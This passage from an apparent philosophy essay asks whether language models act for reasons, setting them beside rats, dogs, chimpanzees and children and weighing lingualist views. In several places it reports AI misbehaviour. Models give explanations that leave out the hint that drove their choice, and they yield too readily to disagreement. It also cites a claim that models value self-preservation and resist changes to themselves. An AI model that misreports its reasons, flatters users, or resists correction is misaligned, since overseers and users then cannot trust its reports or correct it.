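| Sheba | No | Yes with numerals, no with candy |
| Toddlers | From about two or three | Yes from about two, though not in every game |
| Chimpanzees choosing boxes | No | Yes, including on how strong the evidence is |
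| Models given hints | Yes | Partly, and often on a hint they leave out |
| Models whose task or tools change | Yes | Sometimes, with large differences between models |

The evidence about models is too mixed to put a plain "no" in the last column. We should still ask what would follow from a "no", because a fluent speaker without reasons seems at first to count against views that tie reasons to language.

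### Why such a model would not refute lingualism

Lingualism says that a creature needs language to act for reasons, not that language is enough. A fluent model that never acted for a reason would therefore refute only the claim that anything with language acts for reasons. To refute lingualism, we need a creature that acts for reasons and has no language, so the relevant cases are the rats and chimpanzees rather than the models.

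Still, some philosophers have treated fluent speech as a sure sign of a mind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) quotes Descartes, who could not conceive of a machine that gave a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Davidson thought that talking with someone is enough to show that you have the concept of objective truth. If a model can respond fluently in conversation but has no beliefs, then either Davidson was wrong about this or the model isn't really talking.

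Some philosophers deny that models talk. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) argues that models can't learn or understand what causes what. Understanding other minds is a kind of causal understanding, so on this view models lack it. Asserting something requires an intention about what the hearer will recognise, which in turn requires understanding minds. Tiehen concludes that models assert nothing and mean nothing by their sentences. If so, a model that cites the short commute isn't offering a reason, although its user may find one in the text.

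The argument depends heavily on the claim about causes. Tiehen relies on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has long argued that correlations don't settle what causes what. But a model with tools does more than read correlational data. In Ye's experiment, models tried a tool, saw whether it worked, and in some cases changed tools. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a study in which GPT-4 judged whether objects counted as a certain kind of thing, such as a mop. Its judgments depended on what the object was made for, and more strongly on its shape and how somebody used it. People judge in much the same way. The researchers who ran the study hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops, so this is only suggestive.

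Tiehen's requirement may also exclude too much. Children ask for things and refuse them well before they pass the usual false-belief tests. Either two-year-olds perform no speech acts, which is hard to accept, or a simpler understanding of minds is enough. In the second case, we would need to know whether models have that simpler understanding.

A lingualist who follows Tiehen can keep the link between language and reasons by saying that models lack language in the relevant sense. But then "language" means more than the ability to use English sentences appropriately, and the lingualist has to say what else a speaker needs. Lingualists rarely had to answer this when every fluent speaker was a person with a body, a memory and a reputation. The answer also matters for animals. If models lack something that dogs have, it is less obvious that lacking a vocabulary is what keeps dogs from having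 reasons. None of these philosophers puts the point this way, but it follows from taking the two debates together.

### Commitments

Brandom would answer that a speaker takes on commitments. Unlike the trained parrot in his example, language models can say what follows from a claim, but perhaps they still don't commit themselves to defending it.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't act for reasons. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, and its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. A person who breaks a promise can later see that she has broken it, and admit this or try to excuse it. Keshet thinks a model has no point of view from which to do either. Keshet also denies that randomness in a model's answers makes them its own choices, or that a reasoning model is weighing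 solutions as reasons when it writes out several and picks the most common one.

Keshet is right about randomness. Model A chose Elm Street 80 times out of 100, and the other 20 choices don't make it freer than if it had chosen Elm Street every time. The argument from training is weaker. Keshet says that training teaches models which words tend to follow which, and that models produce no text of their own until training is over. But Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency* that developers also let models write their own chains of reasoning and reward the better ones. Even a model trained only to predict words might do more than that. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system only predicts words because its training rewarded that. Evolution favoured rats that left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that a rat pressing a lever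 is only trying to have offspring.

Keshet also focuses on whether models can be morally responsible, which requires more than acting for reasons. A rat may press a lever in order to get sugar, even though nobody would blame it for pressing or ask it to stand by its decision.

We could look for something like a commitment in how a model responds to challenges. Suppose a model recommends Elm Street because of the short commute, and the user replies that the tenant works from home. If the model withdrew its recommendation here, but kept it when the user complained that the street had a silly name, it would be treating its claim as one that only good objections can defeat. A model that withdrew it both times would only be agreeable, and Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to disagreement suggests that some models are.

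Even a well-judged withdrawal may not last because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, current agents typically begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. If a person forgot overnight everything she had said, we could hold her to her claims only for that day. Developers can give a model notes from earlier sessions, so whether a withdrawal lasts depends partly on how they set the model up.

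Of the possible extra requirements, the ability to make commitments suits a lingualist best, because animals don't make claims and so would fail it along with models. But Brandom still has to show that acting for a reason requires this ability, and Okrent's lion already gave us a reason to doubt that it does. Some of what models seem to lack also has little to do with language. A person cares whether she is wrong and has to live with the consequences. Malcolm's dog is closer to this than a model is, since it loses the cat if it picks the wrong tree and may remember the maple the next time it chases the cat.

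### A shared world

Davidson might say that models lack the shared world of his triangle, in which two creatures respond to each other and to the same object. A model that has learned only from text seems to have what other people said, but no access to the objects they were talking about.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a story that Goldstein and Levinstein retell. Two people live on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns their habits of conversation well enough to imitate one of them. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, and Bender and Koller think it could not understand the message or say anything useful about the device.

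Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could do. It might form hypotheses about whatever lies behind the messages, as scientists do about particles they can't see. They also describe a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could use the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different board, the model's next move changed to suit that board.

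So a system can learn from strings of symbols to keep track of something that the symbols only imply. But a game has a few exact rules, whereas catapults and cats don't. And although the board was an object of a sort for the model, nobody was there to disagree with the model about it.

Many current models have both. They can take in pictures as well as text, and a programmer and a model can work on the same file. If the model places the fault in one function and the programmer thinks it is in another, they can run the program to find out. Each responds to the file and to the other. Davidson would ask whether the model ever grasps that its earlier view was *false*. His critics thought it was enough for Malcolm's dog to change course when it heard the cat in the maple, without thinking about its own belief. If that is enough for the dog, it should also be enough for a model that checks another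 function after receiving the error message.

Other philosophers argue that a model's words can be about the world even if the model has no contact with it. I can talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because I picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words could refer in the same way. They may well be right, but this settles little about whether a model acts for reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who knows no French could read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. Whatever her sentences mean, we can't learn from them what she believes.

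Animals meet much of Davidson's requirement. Dogs that hunt together respond to one another and to a deer they can all see. If a lingualist denies that a text-only model acts for reasons because it never encounters the things it talks about, they are faulting the model for lacking something a dog has.

### Needs and stakes of one's own

A language model doesn't get hungry, and nothing bad happens to it when it recommends the wrong flat. This matters a great deal to Barandiaran and Almendros, who hold that an agent must produce and maintain itself, that its norms must come from what it needs in order to keep going, and that it must be the source of what it does. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because they affect its survival, whatever anyone else thinks. A language model doesn't meet them, because people keep it running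 and engineers decide what counts as an error. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can often find their own mistakes if someone asks them to, but don't otherwise notice them. This is less true of reasoning models, which often go back and correct a step before they answer.

Having needs can't be enough for acting for reasons, or the bacterium would do it, and needs may not be necessary either. People often act for reasons that have nothing to do with staying alive, and sometimes for reasons that shorten their lives. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by saying that habits and identities can also sustain themselves and give rise to norms. One of their examples is a philosopher who struggles over a paragraph because she wants to write a good paper. But if a self-sustaining pattern of habits can provide norms, someone will ask why a future model with a long memory couldn't have one.

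Sekatskaya (2026) claims in *Against Coercion* that current models already have a value of self-preservation. This appears to contradict Barandiaran and Almendros, partly because they mean different things by valuing survival. Sekatskaya is a functionalist, which means she defines mental states by what they do, not what they are made of. For her, a system values its survival if its internal states lead it to act in ways that require it to continue as it is. Barandiaran and Almendros would ask for more. Their bacterium has to keep itself going or it falls apart. A model could resist changes to itself, and so value its survival in Sekatskaya's sense, while depending on people for everything that keeps it running.

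Appealing to needs creates a problem for lingualism, because rats, dogs and babies plainly have them. A lingualist could consistently require both needs and language, which would exclude dogs for lacking language and models for lacking needs, and leave only people. But the lingualist would then have to argue for each requirement separately, and Davidson's argument from surprise and Brandom's from assertion are arguments only for requiring language. If needs are what turn mere output into action, Glock can agree and say that this is why he starts with animals.

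### Goals that somebody else has set

Other philosophers ask whether models pursue goals, rather than whether they have needs. Patrick Butlin, whose account Millière and Buckner summarise, counts a system as an agent if it is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, so that it can learn to choose actions that help it towards a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. To have desires, Butlin says, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them by learning. Most of these systems don't meet that standard because their goals come from their designers.

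Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions. Language models do fairly well on pursuing goals. They do badly on autonomy because they wait for a prompt, and on efficacy because they don't act directly on the physical world. Tools have raised their efficacy somewhat, since a model that can send money or delete files can do a lot of damage without a body.

Goldstein and Levinstein are also undecided. They think that models represent the world, and they find it natural to describe a coding agent by what it believes about the program and what it is trying to fix. But the agent's goal comes from the user's request, and its behaviour results from its initial training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's. They worry that this behaviour may come from competing influences rather than a single set of desires.

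The origin of a goal seems less important than this suggests. A sheepdog pens the sheep because the shepherd wants them penned, and an accountant looks for deductions because a client asked her to. The dog still has a reason to run left when the flock breaks left. The dog and the accountant also have goals of their own, which may be part of why we easily see them as agents. But whether a particular action was done for a reason depends more on whether the goal controlled the choice of means. Butlin's condition for agency is close to this, and so are the tests that Heyes and Dickinson proposed. Liu and colleagues' models did badly by this standard, since they continued the old task when the text they were given contained a new one. A patchwork of influences could explain this behavior.

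Sekatskaya is more confident. She credits current reasoning models with "weak reasons-responsiveness" and calls those that also preserve themselves "emergent agents". She expects fully fledged agents, capable of free intentional action, only when models have lasting continuity and stable personalities. In the debate about free will, weak responsiveness usually means that the agent would recognise a good enough reason to do otherwise, and act on it, in at least one possible situation. Model A easily meets this low standard, since it mostly switched flats when the commuting times changed. Even Model B might meet it, if its shift of eight points wasn't chance. Rats meet it too, so this kind of responsiveness can't depend on language. Someone who credits models with it because they reason in words should probably credit rats with it too, since the evidence for rats is better.

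Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest. They start from the fact that we all say ChatGPT answered a question, and mean it literally. They argue that answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answered, we are justified in ascribing those too. This argument relies heavily on ordinary speech, and people also say that a satnav thinks they are on the motorway. The hint experiments give us another reason for caution, because a model can answer "Why did you choose C?" in an ordinary way while leaving out what made it choose C.

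### Whether training can do what evolution did

Hurley wrote before there were models like these, so applying her view to them means extending it. After the first studies of the Othello model, other researchers found that it seemed to work out the board from thousands of small rules, some of which conflicted, rather than from a few principles. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this may make its behaviour less psychological. But Hurley thought that a brain like a bowl of spaghetti would be no threat to rationality, so she would not have held such an untidy mechanism against a model.

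She would have asked what the model could do in unfamiliar conditions. The Othello model's trainers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, but the model played those games as well as the others. It could also suggest suitable moves on boards that no legal game could produce. Larger models are less consistent. Millière and Buckner report that some models can solve advanced mathematics problems but still go wrong on variations of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

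The harder part of Hurley's view is the possibility of mistake, which she based on functions that evolution supplies. Training might supply them for models, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does. Training keeps the settings that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and the adjustments in training are not, because both processes create a distinction between pursuing a goal normally and abnormally.

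Even if training gives a system's internal states functions, these may not include tracking facts about the world. Butlin doubted in 2021 that learning to predict words could give such states the function of tracking anything except words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training can do this. They argue that rewarding accurate answers favours internal states that help to get the facts right, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts.

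This reply works better for a model's choices than for its explanations. If the people who rate a model's advice know which flats turned out to suit their tenants, training will favour whatever helps the model choose suitable flats. If the model then picks an unsuitable flat because it came first in the list, it has failed at something training shaped it to do, and Hurley could call this a mistake, provided the model was flexible enough. But the raters usually can't see what caused the choice, so training favours explanations that please them, and a false explanation is not in itself a failure by the standard of the training.

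Neither Hurley nor the philosophers who have written about training make this distinction, and it is less sharp than it sounds. Adults also reward children for acceptable explanations, and they can't observe children's reasons directly either. But a parent who hears "I'm not hungry" can check by offering a biscuit. Developers could also check explanations, by rewarding those that match a cause they had planted, and Plunkett and colleagues' training on correct reports was a step towards this.

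### Islands in a system that can talk about everything

Language is an obvious way to connect Hurley's islands of practical rationality. The imaginary monkey that could rank its companions but not its trees might be able to rank both if it had a word for "more than" that applied to both dominance and fruit. Sheba's numerals may have made a similar connection on a small scale.

Language models seem to have some islands, although we might expect them to have none if language bridges islands, since their training text covers nearly every subject. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models several reasoning problems, including Wason's card task. Like people, the models did better with realistic material than with abstract letters and numbers, and they were more likely to make mistakes when the logically correct conclusion was unbelievable.

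The reason may be that factual knowledge interferes with reasoning. According to Millière and Buckner, there is evidence that a model can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms on any subject, but that facts stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is false. This closely resembles Boysen and Berntson's account of Sheba, who knew the rule but could not follow it when she saw candy. If the comparison holds, the model already has the general ability, and the remaining difficulty is getting that ability to determine the answer.

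So a creature may need language, or something like it, to have general reasons, and still lack them once it has language. This is consistent with Hurley's claim, which was only that an animal could have reasons without being able to generalize them. But it suggests that being able to state a general rule is different from acting on it in every situation it covers.

### Glock and the order of having and giving reasons

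Glock doesn't need to mention language to deny that a text-only model acts for reasons. Such a model neither perceives nor needs anything, so what it does isn't even behaviour in his sense, and he can rule it out before asking whether it can respond in different ways to the same situation. This is a more comfortable position than the lingualist's. Glock never thought that reasons came from language, so he doesn't have to explain why a system with so much language is still missing something.

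A model with a camera and tools would be a harder case for Glock. It has something like perception, and some models change what they do when their tools fail. Glock would then have to rely on needs alone and explain why a creature must need something before a fact can be its reason. He could hardly answer that having needs is part of what we mean by "behaviour", since he objects when lingualists settle the question about animals by definition.

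Language models may also be a counterexample to Glock's claim that a creature couldn't develop the ability to reflect on its reasons unless it already had reasons. A model can compare two reasons, find one of them weak and keep answering "why?" with "because" for as long as someone asks. By the test Glock applies to small children, it has at least begun to master the concept of a reason. If it has no reasons, it seems to have learned to reflect on reasons without having any.

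Glock could reply that a language model only produces sentences like those of people who are reflecting, or that reasons did come first, among the people who wrote the training text. On the second reply, his claim is true of the species that invented the practice but not of every system that later learns it. He would be conceding something, but it would matter little to the dispute about animals, because they don't learn by reading. As far as these works show, Glock has not been asked to choose between the two replies.

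### What a stated reason is worth as evidence

Researchers who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for signs, such as how it treats a wound. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, two philosophers who study animal minds, worry that a language model can reproduce the signs of a mind whether or not it has one, because it has learned from huge amounts of text in which people often describe those signs. The signs can be convincing, and Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67 per cent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, with more frequent users attributing more.

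The same worry applies to reasons. Suppose that 60 in 100 children say "I've seen that one" when a dull cartoon has put them off a picture, and only 10 in 100 say it when something else has. Hearing the remark then multiplies the odds that the cartoon was the reason by six. Now suppose a model cites the short commute 95 times out of 100 whether or not the commute affected its choice, because that is what people say about flats. Hearing the explanation leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence that the choice depended on the commute, however well the model puts it.

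Knowing how the model learned to talk is therefore an undermining defeater. The training text could account for the model's explanation, just as the stone in the chimpanzees' box could account for the rattle, but the explanation might still be true. People who conclude from this that models *have* no reasons make the same mistake as a chimpanzee that concludes from the stone that the box has no food.

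The worry also applies to written reasoning. Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right, and that some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. The written steps may help in a way that has little to do with their content.

Some signs are harder to copy than others. Plunkett and colleagues' models couldn't have copied their reports of Macbeth's random preferences from ordinary text. Lampinen and colleagues found that models were less confident about problems that people took longer to solve. Imitation is a less obvious explanation here because text rarely records how long its author hesitated, although people may also make more mistakes in print on the harder problems.

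A model's denials are no better as evidence. A model asked whether it acted for a reason of its own may reply that it is only a program and has no reasons. Sekatskaya says that developers instruct models to regard themselves as passive tools. If a model would give that answer whether or not it was true, the answer is not evidence either way.
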